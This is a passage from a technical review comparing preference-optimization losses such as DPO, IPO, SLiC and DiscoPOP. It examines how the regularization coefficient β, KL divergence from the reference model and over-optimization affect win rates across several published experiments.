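The points for different values of β also formed a single curve. A run with a low β passes through the levels of KL divergence where a run with a higher β spends most of its time, so changing β can partly substitute for changing the training time. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that, for any of the losses, some combination of β and number of steps will give a specified level of performance. This substitution doesn't work at extreme values of β. With the logistic loss, β = 0.01 quickly moved the policy past the peak of the curve, while β = 100 kept it so close to the reference policy that it struggled to reach the peak.

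It is hard to tell how similar the curves are, because each win rate comes from only 256 prompts. At a win rate of 12%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so two checkpoints could easily differ by 5 points through chance alone, and a true gap of 4 points would be easy to miss. A 4-point gap would be large against such a strong opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that wins 12% of its comparisons with the golden policy should beat one that wins 8% in about 61% of direct comparisons. The many checkpoints near the peak reduce the uncertainty, but Tang and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests. They do mention that the exponential loss came out slightly ahead and that this might not be statistically significant. The follow-up used 2,048 prompts for the same kind of measurement, which would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points.

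Each set of points also includes all the values of β, both learning rates and every stage of training. Overlap between these sets is weaker evidence than a match between their quality–KL frontiers, which contain only the best points at each level of KL divergence. Still, a loss with a much worse frontier would have stood out.

### Which β worked best

Tang and colleagues compared values of β by peak win rate, which they defined for each loss and β as the 90th percentile of the win rates during training. With 20 checkpoints per setting, this is roughly the second- or third-best result, so a single lucky evaluation has little influence. But the measure favors a β that keeps the policy near its best KL divergence for several checkpoints over one that moves the policy past it quickly. A different length of training could therefore have changed which β scored best.

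The squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked near β = 1, and the other four mostly peaked near β = 10. At large β, the median KL divergence during training was lowest for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher for the hinge loss, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. At small β, the six losses were hardly distinguishable.

Tang and colleagues say that theory predicts these differences. It correctly predicts that the logistic loss needs a larger β than the squared loss. The table compares the result for each loss with the prediction from its curvature at zero. It also shows how much of the loss's initial push on the margin remains when βρ reaches 1 and 2. A negative number means that the loss pulls the margin back.

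| Loss | Best β predicted from curvature, if squared is best at 1 | Push left at βρ = 1 | Push left at βρ = 2 | Best β observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | 0 | −100% | about 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| Exponential | 1 | 37% | 14% | about 10 |
| Savage | 2 | 42% | 10% | about 10 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 2 | 54% | 24% | about 10 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | no prediction | falls from 100% to 0 | 0 | about 10 |

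The curvature prediction fails most clearly for the exponential loss, which should have peaked at the same β as the squared loss but behaved like the logistic loss instead. The expansion behind the prediction requires βρ to be small, not just ρ. At β = 10, a margin of 0.1 gives βρ = 1, so a run soon leaves the range in which the expansion is accurate.

Tang and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the tail of each loss, meaning its shape at large margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses always push the margin higher, whereas the other three stop at βρ = 1. A loss that never stops needs a larger β to restrain the policy equally. This explanation groups the exponential loss correctly, but it also led Tang and colleagues to expect the hinge loss to regularize as strongly as the squared loss, and it did not.

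The hinge probably ended up in between because its gradient stays at full strength until a pair reaches the target, whereas the squared loss's gradient has fallen by half midway there. All pairs share the model's weights, so updates for pairs still short of the target can move other pairs past it, where the hinge has no gradient to bring them back.

A rough calculation shows that the tail could produce a tenfold gap. If the squared loss at β = 1 and the logistic loss at β = 10 both end with margins near 1, then βρ is about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for the logistic. A βρ of 10 is far along the logistic tail, but the long DPO run by Agarwal and colleagues reached 7.3, with an average margin of 73 at β = 0.1.

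The logistic loss would push the margin especially high if the labels for a pair never disagreed. The follow-up always labelled the response that the golden model scored higher as the winner, so its labels were consistent in this way. If the original sweep did this too, it tested the losses on the kind of data for which the margins they settle at differ most.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. It spans only two steps on this grid, from 1 to 5 to 10, and the grid did not include β = 2, the predicted optimum for the logistic loss. In a separate breakdown of the logistic runs, Tang and colleagues name β near 1 as the best overall across training, which would leave no gap. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite order on the same kind of task, with DPO doing best at 0.1 and IPO about equally good from 0.1 to 1. The sweep is good evidence that the best β can differ between losses, but it doesn't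 give a reliable ratio for converting one loss's best β into another's.

### Why the losses coincide at small β

Tang and colleagues attribute the lack of distinction between the losses at small β to the weak link between KL divergence and the dataset penalty, which is the average of ½ρ² over the training pairs. They tracked both quantities for the squared loss at values of β from 0.001 to 100, measuring every 200 steps at the start, when the penalty changes fastest, and every 2,000 steps after that.

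Under strong regularization, KL divergence is ten times the penalty, which is surprisingly high. For small changes to the policy, it would be about half the penalty if the dataset's summaries were typical of what the model itself writes. By this measure, the model changed around twenty times as much on its own summaries as on those in the dataset. Tang and colleagues warn that small changes in the penalty could make training unstable, although a suitable learning rate might help.

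The losses also coincide for a simpler reason. While βρ is below 0.1, the slope of each loss is within 10% of its value at zero. At β = 0.01, this holds until the margin reaches 10. Within this range, each loss is close to a straight line, and the lines differ only in steepness. Tang and colleagues used the Adafactor optimizer, which, like Adam, mostly cancels differences in steepness, so the six losses give nearly the same training run while margins stay in this range.

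The losses therefore agree almost automatically at small β, so their agreement there is little evidence about whether the choice of loss matters. Low-β runs also supply many of the points at high KL divergence, so some of the overlap on that side of the peak is expected for the same reason. The runs with β of about 1 or more are a better test. In those runs, the losses behave differently at the same β but still reach similar peaks.

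### Human labels and a different judge

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge. In their preprint, they compare the losses using this experiment alone. They tried eight values of β between 0.001 and 100 and evaluated only the last checkpoint, after 20,000 steps. PaLM 2 compared each policy's summaries with the reference policy's on 2,000 examples.

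All six losses did best at β between 0.1 and 1, with similar peaks, and performance dropped faster when β was too large than when it was too small. The tenfold shift from the first experiment did not clearly reappear, possibly because human labels conflict more than a model's do. Conflicting labels give the logistic loss a minimum at a finite margin, so its tail matters less and the smaller shift predicted from curvature should be more accurate. The experiments also differ in judge, opponent and choice of checkpoint, any of which could have moved the best β. A twofold shift would be hard to see because the only value tested between 0.1 and 1 was 0.5.

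Similar win rates against a weak opponent can hide real differences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, whose evaluation method Tang and colleagues adopted, two policies won 99.0% and 98.2% of comparisons with the starting model, yet the second beat the first in 59.8% of direct comparisons. Tang and colleagues also compared the losses directly, using the β = 0.1 checkpoint for each. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the loss in the row won against the loss in the column.

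| | Logistic | Squared | Hinge | Exponential | Truncated quadratic | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50 | 48 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 48 |
| Squared | 51 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 53 | 50 |
| Hinge | 49 | 46 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 48 |
| Exponential | 52 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| Truncated quadratic | 49 | 46 | 49 | 48 | 50 | 46 |
| Savage | 51 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 53 | 50 |

Opposite cells always add up to 99, so Tang and colleagues seem to have cut off the decimals instead of rounding. The squared loss's exact score against the hinge would then be between 53% and 54%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives a 95% interval of at most 2.3 points either way for 2,000 such comparisons. Three results fall clearly outside it: the squared loss against the hinge, the squared loss against the truncated quadratic, and Savage against the truncated quadratic. With fifteen pairs of losses, chance would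 put about one outside. Some of these policies probably differ slightly in quality, but the interval covers only the sampling of summaries and the judge's choices. A second training run with the same loss might score a few points differently, and Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The comparison of the squared loss with the truncated quadratic is the most interesting of the three. The two losses are identical until βρ reaches 1, and beyond that only the squared loss penalizes larger margins, so changing β cannot turn one into the other. If the gap of about 7 points between their shares is real, it comes from the shape of the tail. The comparison of DPO with IPO is less informative, because IPO's lead is within the interval and using a β of 0.1 for both regularizes them unequally.

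Agarwal and colleagues saw DPO collapse after about 2,000 steps on the same kind of task, but Tang and colleagues found it still almost level with IPO after 20,000 steps at the same β of 0.1. These results are hard to reconcile. Different learning rates or batch sizes might explain the discrepancy, but until someone has tested that, neither experiment can settle how DPO behaves in long training.

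### Model size and scope

One appendix gives the size of the trained policies as 700 million parameters and another as 110 million, though both describe the "large" T5X model. The higher number is almost certainly right. Calandriello and colleagues give 770 million for that model, as does the follow-up, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* lists 110 million as the size of the "small" one. The appendix also gives a training length of 200,000 steps where the main text gives 20,000, but the evaluation schedule fits only the shorter run.

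Even 770 million parameters is small for a language model. A larger model could fit individual labels more closely, which would push the margins further into the range where the losses differ. The 256 prompts in the first experiment came from the training set, so that experiment did not test the policies on unfamiliar posts. Both experiments used a single task with short outputs, and the preprint claims only that β matters more than the loss in "this particular case".

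## Win rate against distance from the reference model in DPO, IPO and SLiC

In their over-optimization paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared the logistic, squared and hinge losses on models up to nine times as large as those in the six-loss sweep. They recorded both KL divergence and win rate during training, so their results bear on the stronger claim that the losses have the same quality–KL frontier.

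### Sixty-three runs on Reddit summaries

The experiments used Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each size was fine-tuned on example summaries, then trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for 63 runs in total. SLiC here means the hinge loss with reference ratios. Each run made one pass over 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 720 steps, with four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

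GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for a person on this task. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues for the original DPO paper, GPT-4 agreed with people about DPO's summaries 67 to 70% of the time, depending on the prompt, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. The small number of posts is a bigger problem. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of more than 4 points.

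The over-optimization study also trained only one model per setting to save compute. In the same paper's toy decision tree, repeated DPO runs at the same β moved different amounts of probability onto paths outside the data. Language models might vary between runs in the same way.

### The rise and fall of the win rate

Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The most weakly regularized runs mostly peaked after about a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate reached its full value only at step 150, so these runs peaked soon after warmup ended. The first checkpoint came at about the same point, so the true peak could be earlier. Anyone who evaluated only the final checkpoint would have blamed the loss or its β for a decline that earlier stopping would have avoided.

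At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models, started to over-optimize almost immediately and reached a much lower win rate. The larger models did better over a single pass through the data, although Azar and colleagues had worried that memorization of labels would get worse with size.

However, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO training on the same kind of data pushed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against its starting point well below 50% by the second epoch. Rafailov and colleagues also found the hump with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, where they tested DPO and SLiC but not IPO.

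### A formula for the hump

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that, when reinforcement learning optimizes a learned reward model, the true reward follows

R(d) = d(a − b·log d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Rafailov and colleagues fitted this formula to their win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The fit is therefore good evidence that √KL is the right horizontal axis, but it gives little reason to prefer the logarithmic term.

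The formula still gives a useful idea of how precisely β needs tuning. The reward peaks at d* = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d*. At any other distance d, the reward is a fraction x(1 − log x) of this maximum, with x = d/d*. Since R(0) = 0, R must be the gain over the starting model.

| KL divergence, relative to its best value | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 85% |
| ½ | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
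| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

The peak in win rate is broad. A β that puts the KL divergence within a factor of two of its best value loses less than a tenth of the gain, and regularizing too strongly lowers the win rate less than regularizing too weakly. For example, if the maximum gain is 20 points, a run at twice the best KL loses only about 1.5 points, half the standard error of one win rate in this study. Two losses can therefore have nearly the same peak win rate on a coarse grid even if their best runs are at quite different distances from the reference policy.

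### Whether IPO resists over-optimization

DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO seemed less prone to over-optimization and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters, its win rate showed "little to no" decline. Rafailov and colleagues connect this with Azar and colleagues' argument that the logistic loss fails to enforce the KL constraint.

IPO regularizes more strongly than DPO at equal β, so its lower KL is not evidence of a better frontier. The similarity between SLiC and DPO is also consistent with the six-loss sweep, where both worked best at about the same β.

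The lack of a decline in IPO's win rate at 6.9 billion parameters would be stronger evidence if IPO's runs reached KL levels at which the win rates of DPO and SLiC had already declined. Rafailov and colleagues show the KL ranges only in plots and do not compare win rates at equal KL. Their text suggests that the IPO runs covered a smaller range of KL. They used the same seven values of β for every loss, which tilts IPO's sweep towards strong regularization, and they write that the largest IPO model had better control over KL and declined little. Runs that stay close to the reference policy have little chance to show over-optimization. By the formula above, IPO's runs could even have reached twice the best KL without a visible drop in win rate.

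The most weakly regularized runs would be the most informative, because in those runs the losses hardly differ until the margins reach a sizeable fraction of 1/β. If IPO still ended up with a much lower KL, the likely cause would be that the squared loss pulls margins towards a target, which the logistic loss doesn't do at any β. But DPO can also reach a lower KL with a larger β or earlier stopping, so the important comparison is between the two models' quality at a similar KL.

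These results, like DPO's late collapse in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, support choosing IPO as the safer method when training cannot be monitored. They do not establish that IPO produces better summaries than DPO at the same distance from the reference policy. Testing that would require extending IPO's sweep to smaller β until its KL range overlaps DPO's, and judging roughly 2,200 posts per model to detect a 3-point gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues later plotted frontiers for Llama 3 models with all their methods tuned.

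### Cheap signals for choosing β

Rafailov and colleagues found that training statistics do not show which β is best, so they are no substitute for sampling from every checkpoint and paying a judge, which is expensive. Under DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly had little or no correlation with its win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within a single model size. The loss value was no better a predictor of win rate.

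The log-probability of the preferred responses is more informative, although it unexpectedly falls as the model moves away from the reference. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on preferred responses, so these resemble its own output. The average of log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] is then approximately −KL(π_ref, π), which has to fall as the two models diverge. This KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the usual one. Win rates plotted against its square root had the same hump, so a moderate fall in log-probability accompanied improvement and a large one accompanied decline. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the sharp fall caused DPO's collapse, but it might only be another measure of how far the model had moved.

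Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small β is risky under any of the losses, with an argument that doesn't depend on the function f. A language model generates one token at a time, so its scores for possible next tokens can be treated as estimates Q of future reward. The value of a partial response is then β·log Σ exp(Q/β), summed over the possible next tokens. As β shrinks, this value approaches the largest Q, which may be an overestimate for a token that the preference data never covered.

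### Changes that do move the curve

Several changes to other parts of the method shift the relation between quality and KL, which makes the similar results for DPO and SLiC more informative. At 2.8 billion parameters, adding a length correction to the training objective changed this relation, although the model still over-optimized, perhaps even more than before. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the training data to stand in for the model's own responses. Under weak regularization, this gave better win rates than the baselines at a much lower KL divergence, averaged over three seeds. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that adjusting the strength of the KL penalty gave a higher best score than DPO reached with four values of β.

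These changes alter the margin, the weight of each example or the penalty's strength, but they keep the margin loss. Changing the weights deals directly with the gap between dataset responses and the model's own, which no choice of f can close.

Length also complicates comparisons at low KL. Rafailov and colleagues regressed log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] on the length of the model's summaries and found that length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for smaller KL budgets. Length therefore makes up a larger share of what a model has learned when it has moved only slightly from the reference. If one loss looks better than another at low KL, it may only have changed the length of the summaries faster.

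### Frontiers on a task with a known reward

Even a good judge only approximates the quality of a summary. The original DPO paper avoids this problem with an artificial task, in which GPT-2 models continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews and a sentiment classifier scores how positive the result is. This score is the true reward by definition. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs from each set, and always labelled the more positive continuation as the winner.

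"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on sentiment generation at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, measuring reward and KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The experiment did not include IPO or SLiC, so it shows that the logistic loss optimizes well on this task, but not that another margin loss would do worse.

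The "unlikelihood" baseline, however, is in effect a margin loss. It raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with an optional weight on the second term. When the two terms have equal weight, the loss is the straight line f(βρ) = −βρ, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Changing β then only rescales the gradient, so no β can keep the model near the reference policy. Unlikelihood had a worse frontier than DPO on the sentiment task, and on Reddit posts it produced summaries that repeated one word dozens of times. The choice of f can therefore stop mattering after tuning only among functions that flatten or turn upwards as the margin grows, since β can regularize only through that change in slope.

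### Losses written by a language model

SLiC does appear in a later set of IMDb frontiers. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, compared it with DPO and with losses that GPT-4 had invented. They showed GPT-4 the code and scores of existing losses and asked for a new one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the proposal, reported its score back and repeated the process for about 100 losses. The one they favored, DiscoPOP, blends two familiar functions. With z = βρ,

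f(z) = (1 − s)·log(1 + e^(−z)) + s·e^(−z), where s = σ(z/0.05)

The weight s is close to 0 when z is clearly negative and close to 1 when z is clearly positive. So DiscoPOP is almost the logistic loss on pairs the model ranks wrongly and almost the exponential loss on pairs it ranks correctly. Near zero, the exponential loss is higher than the logistic loss, so switching between them creates a bump. The slope at z = 0 is about +0.78, so training initially decreases the margin instead of increasing it. At β = 0.05, the loss has a local minimum at ρ = −2.4 and a local maximum at ρ = 1.4.

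Most pairs get over the bump anyway, presumably because training steps are large compared with its width. Lu and colleagues found that about 1.35% of the IMDb training pairs ended up between the two points. The two responses in these pairs had unusually similar sentiment scores, so the bump may filter out doubtful labels.

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs at nine values of β and plotted the frontier of reward against KL for the six from 0.025 to 1. At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP did better than DPO on both reward and KL. Doing better on both is an advantage whatever the nominal β, so the two curves do separate there. At 0.5 and 1, the two losses followed similar trends, although DiscoPOP generally kept a somewhat higher reward. DiscoPOP's lead over SLiC was slight and limited to β = 0.05 and 0.1. Lu and colleagues do not mention a gap between SLiC and DPO, and they did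 not include IPO.

These curves should be read with caution because each point averages ten rounds of text generation, which reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues also report that KL increased at the two largest values of β, where stronger regularization should have reduced it. They don't explain the increase, which could be a sign that some runs were unstable.

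DiscoPOP also works over a limited range of β. The bump in its loss has a fixed width in z, so at β = 0.01 it stretches from ρ = −12 to ρ = 7. At that setting the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the local minimum is the cause. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and the model collapsed. DPO's convex loss has no such local minimum, so even if DiscoPOP's frontier is slightly better, DiscoPOP is harder to tune.

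Lu and colleagues ran their other comparisons at a fixed β of 0.05. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten, DPO scored 7.89, SLiC 7.88, IPO 7.84 and DiscoPOP 7.92. A publicly released DPO model that followed the same recipe scored 7.81. The two DPO models differed by 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 range across DPO, SLiC and IPO, and more than DiscoPOP's 0.03 lead over DPO.

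Results on AlpacaEval 2 were similar. DiscoPOP's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 14.8%, compared with 12.8% for Lu and colleagues' own DPO model and 14.7% for the released DPO model. On Reddit summaries, DPO beat the human-written versions 88% of the time, and SLiC beat them 83% of the time. But against the starting model, they won 54% and 53% of the time, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

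### How the best distance depends on the amount of data

A β that suits one dataset may not suit a larger one, because more preference data should allow a model to move further before it over-optimizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much further. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget K, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. The average gain over the reference policy is then at most

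σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Because of the first term in the minimum, a policy's gain can grow at most in proportion to the distance it moves, d = √K, which helps explain why √KL works well as the horizontal axis. The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2·log n). The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average.

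The bound holds regardless of how the policy uses the comparisons, so within this model it applies to DPO, IPO and SLiC. It implies that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks over-optimization without increasing the achievable gain.

Increasing the dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data only about doubles the best KL. If the formula for the hump also holds, a developer who kept the old KL would lose about 5% of the possible gain. The best β could change by more than this suggests, because a larger dataset usually means more training steps, which increase KL at any given β.

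Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels, then used them to select from or reweight up to 8,192 responses per prompt. √(log M) fitted the growth in the highest true reward with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models.

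These experiments measured how high the peak was. The rule for the KL budget concerns where the peak lies, and it rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and left that for future work, so nobody has yet checked the rule on a model trained with a margin loss. Such a model can drift towards responses that the reference policy would not produce and the dataset does not contain, which cannot happen when responses are selected from a fixed pool.

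## Benchmark comparisons in which every method is tuned

Unlike Rafailov and colleagues, who used the same values of β for every loss, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately, on newer models and a wider range of tasks. They found almost no difference between the best scores of DPO and IPO. This is the most thorough test so far of the weakest version of the claim, that peak scores match after tuning. The result doesn't extend to SLiC, because the study includes no hinge loss.

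### Eight methods on five models

Of the eight methods in the study, only DPO and IPO apply different functions to the same log-ratio margin, so only the comparison between them bears directly on the choice of f. SimPO and ORPO are also pairwise, but they apply DPO's logistic function to other quantities. ORPO uses the difference in log-odds, log[π/(1 − π)]. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) as pointwise.

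The easiest task, summarizing Reddit posts, used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The general instruction task used the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all trained on 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. The mathematics task used Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each run took 3 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or one to two GPU-days, and the whole project used about 651 GPU-days.

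Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO equally on the Llama models, trying six values of the coefficient and three learning rates for each. They dropped a planned fourth, lower learning rate for these two methods because scores had fallen steadily as the rate decreased. Each peak score is therefore the best of 18 runs, and neither method benefits from extra attempts. Other methods got more or fewer runs; SimPO, for example, had only one learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model.

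Untuned comparisons can be very misleading, as results for ORPO and ASFT show. In their original forms, these methods have no β and combine preference training with ordinary fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two stages and added a β that multiplies the score. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points and ASFT's by 43 compared with β = 1. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.5 and 8.3 points.

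### DPO and IPO scores

The table gives the best result for each method. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests, and the mathematics score is the average success rate over six sets of problems with checkable answers.

| Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3B, win rate (%) | 91.2 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B, length-controlled (%) | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
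| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B, length-controlled (%) | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 0.8 |
| ArenaHard, Llama 3B (%) | 6.8 (5.8 to 7.7) | 6.8 (5.8 to 7.9) |
| ArenaHard, Llama 8B (%) | 19.0 (17.1 to 20.8) | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.6) |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3B (out of 10) | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| MT-Bench, Llama 8B (out of 10) | 5.31 | 5.22 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B (%) | 30.2 ± 0.2 | 30.0 ± 0.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 14B (%) | 32.8 ± 0.2 | 32.3 ± 0.1 |

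The figures after ± are standard errors, and the ranges for ArenaHard are confidence intervals. The standard error for the summaries follows from the sample of 500 posts. IPO won one more comparison than DPO on that sample. Win rates on that test are close to the maximum, so it could miss a real difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that wins 93% of its comparisons should win about 60% of the time against one that wins 90%.

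IPO's lead of 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 is the largest difference between the two methods in percentage terms. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the lead is unremarkable. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report the mean of each method's three best settings, which is less sensitive to one lucky run, and by that measure IPO's lead shrinks to 0.9 points (27.1 against 26.2). The choice of summary can change the ranking. ORPO has the highest peak of all eight methods, 28.3%, but its top-three mean is 25.7%, lower than DPO's.

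The mathematics result at 14 billion parameters instead favors DPO, by half a point or about 2.4 standard errors. But those errors come from four random seeds that seem to control only how answers are sampled, so they leave out the variation between training runs of the same method. AMC23, a set of contest problems, contributes the most to the gap, and its scores also varied the most between seeds. DPO's leads of 0.09 and 0.10 on MT-Bench are similar to the 0.08 difference between two DPO models trained with the same recipe in the work by Lu and colleagues.

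A coarse grid can create gaps of this size by itself. Neighbouring values of β in the Llama sweeps are up to a factor of five apart. If KL divergence varies inversely with β, and quality follows the hump-shaped formula that Rafailov and colleagues fitted, a method whose true optimum falls between two values could lose about 8% of its possible gain. Preference training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score by roughly 17 points, so the loss would be about 1.4 points, which happens to equal IPO's lead. The real loss is probably smaller, because trying several learning rates partly makes up for the coarse spacing of β.

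Many comparisons that count as tuned use even coarser grids. For example, *Soft Preference Optimization* lists 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 as the values for both DPO's β and IPO's τ in its 2024 experiments. By the same calculation, tenfold steps could reduce a method's gain by up to 15%.

Some papers report larger gaps between the methods. *AlphaDPO* (2024) gives length-controlled win rates of 40.2% for DPO and 35.9% for IPO on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, but on Mistral 7B IPO leads by 22.3% to 20.3%. If IPO's squared loss were simply worse than DPO's logistic loss, the order should not reverse between models. A regularization coefficient poorly matched to the model could cause the reversal, but so could a real interaction between the loss and the model.

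### How weak the regularization was at the best settings

On UltraFeedback, the best coefficients were very small. The best IPO run on the 8-billion-parameter model used τ = 0.001, which sets the target margin at 1/(2τ) = 500. DPO's best β was 0.003. At a margin of 100, the gradient of the logistic loss with that β would still be 85% of its initial size, and the gradient of the squared loss would be 80% of its initial size.

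Gorbatovski and colleagues do not report the margins their models reached, but unless these were in the hundreds, both losses were nearly linear throughout training. In that case, the learning rate and the single pass through the data were mostly what limited the model. An earlier version of the paper also shows that methods with the same score have the same gradient direction in the limit of small β. The tie on UltraFeedback is therefore good news for a developer who only wants a strong model, but, like the agreement at small β in the six-loss sweep, it is weak evidence about the shape of f.

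Gradient clipping probably made IPO and DPO even more alike. The training code limited the norm of each gradient to 2. As written in the paper, IPO's loss has a slope of −1/τ at the start of training, or −1,000 at τ = 0.001, while DPO's slope at β = 0.003 is −0.0015. Clipping would therefore have cut nearly every IPO gradient to the same length, however far the margins were from their target on average. Adam does something similar for DPO by rescaling small gradients.

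The mathematics runs with Qwen 7B are a better test of the loss's shape. The best settings were β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.05 for IPO, so IPO's target margin was only 10. At that margin, DPO's logistic loss retains 54% of its initial gradient, while IPO's squared loss has a gradient of zero. If the margins went well past 10, as they did in the long DPO run by Agarwal and colleagues, the two losses treated many pairs quite differently. The scores were still within 0.2 points of each other. I would put more weight on this tie than on any of the UltraFeedback results, though it comes from one model on one task.

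### Testing the predicted ratio between coefficients

Under the small-margin expansion, IPO should behave like DPO when τ is a quarter of DPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues list six pairs of best settings that can be used to check this.

| Model and task | DPO's best β | Predicted τ | IPO's best τ | Ratio of β to τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 10 |
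| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.00075 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.005 | 10 |

The predicted ratio is 4 and the observed ratios run from 2 to 10, but the grid for τ was coarse. In every row, IPO's best τ is either the tested value closest to the prediction or the one next to it. The geometric mean of the ratios is 5.6, and with only six cases and so much scatter, the difference from 4 could easily be chance.

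A ratio somewhat above 4 would also make sense, because the best conversion depends on how much the raters agree. Matching the two losses' resting points gives a ratio of 5.5 for pairs with 90% agreement and 9.4 for pairs with 99%. We cannot distinguish between these values from the data, but the data are evidence against the tenfold shift in the first experiment by Tang and colleagues. That shift would be a ratio of 20 in this notation, twice the highest ratio in the table.

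The best settings are uncertain. For the 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the three best DPO runs averaged 11.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so several settings were practically tied and which one ranked first was partly due to chance. In three of the six rows, DPO and IPO also did best at different learning rates, which changes the best coefficient.

For someone choosing a β, the differences between rows matter more than those between columns. DPO's best value varies by a factor of 33 across the six cases and IPO's by a factor of 50. A developer who knows the right β for DPO can get close to the right τ for IPO on the same model and data by dividing by four or five, but a β taken from another task could be off by far more than any conversion error. Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted AlpacaEval 2 scores against the learning rate divided by β. For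 each method, the curves for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models had nearly the same shape, shifted slightly sideways, so a sweep on the small model might narrow the search on the larger one.

### Quality at a given KL divergence

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured KL divergence on validation prompts and plotted quality–KL frontiers. For each β, they kept the learning rate that gave the highest quality. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods made up the best part of the frontier. On the 3-billion-parameter model, there was no clear separation between the methods' frontiers for either summaries or general instructions.

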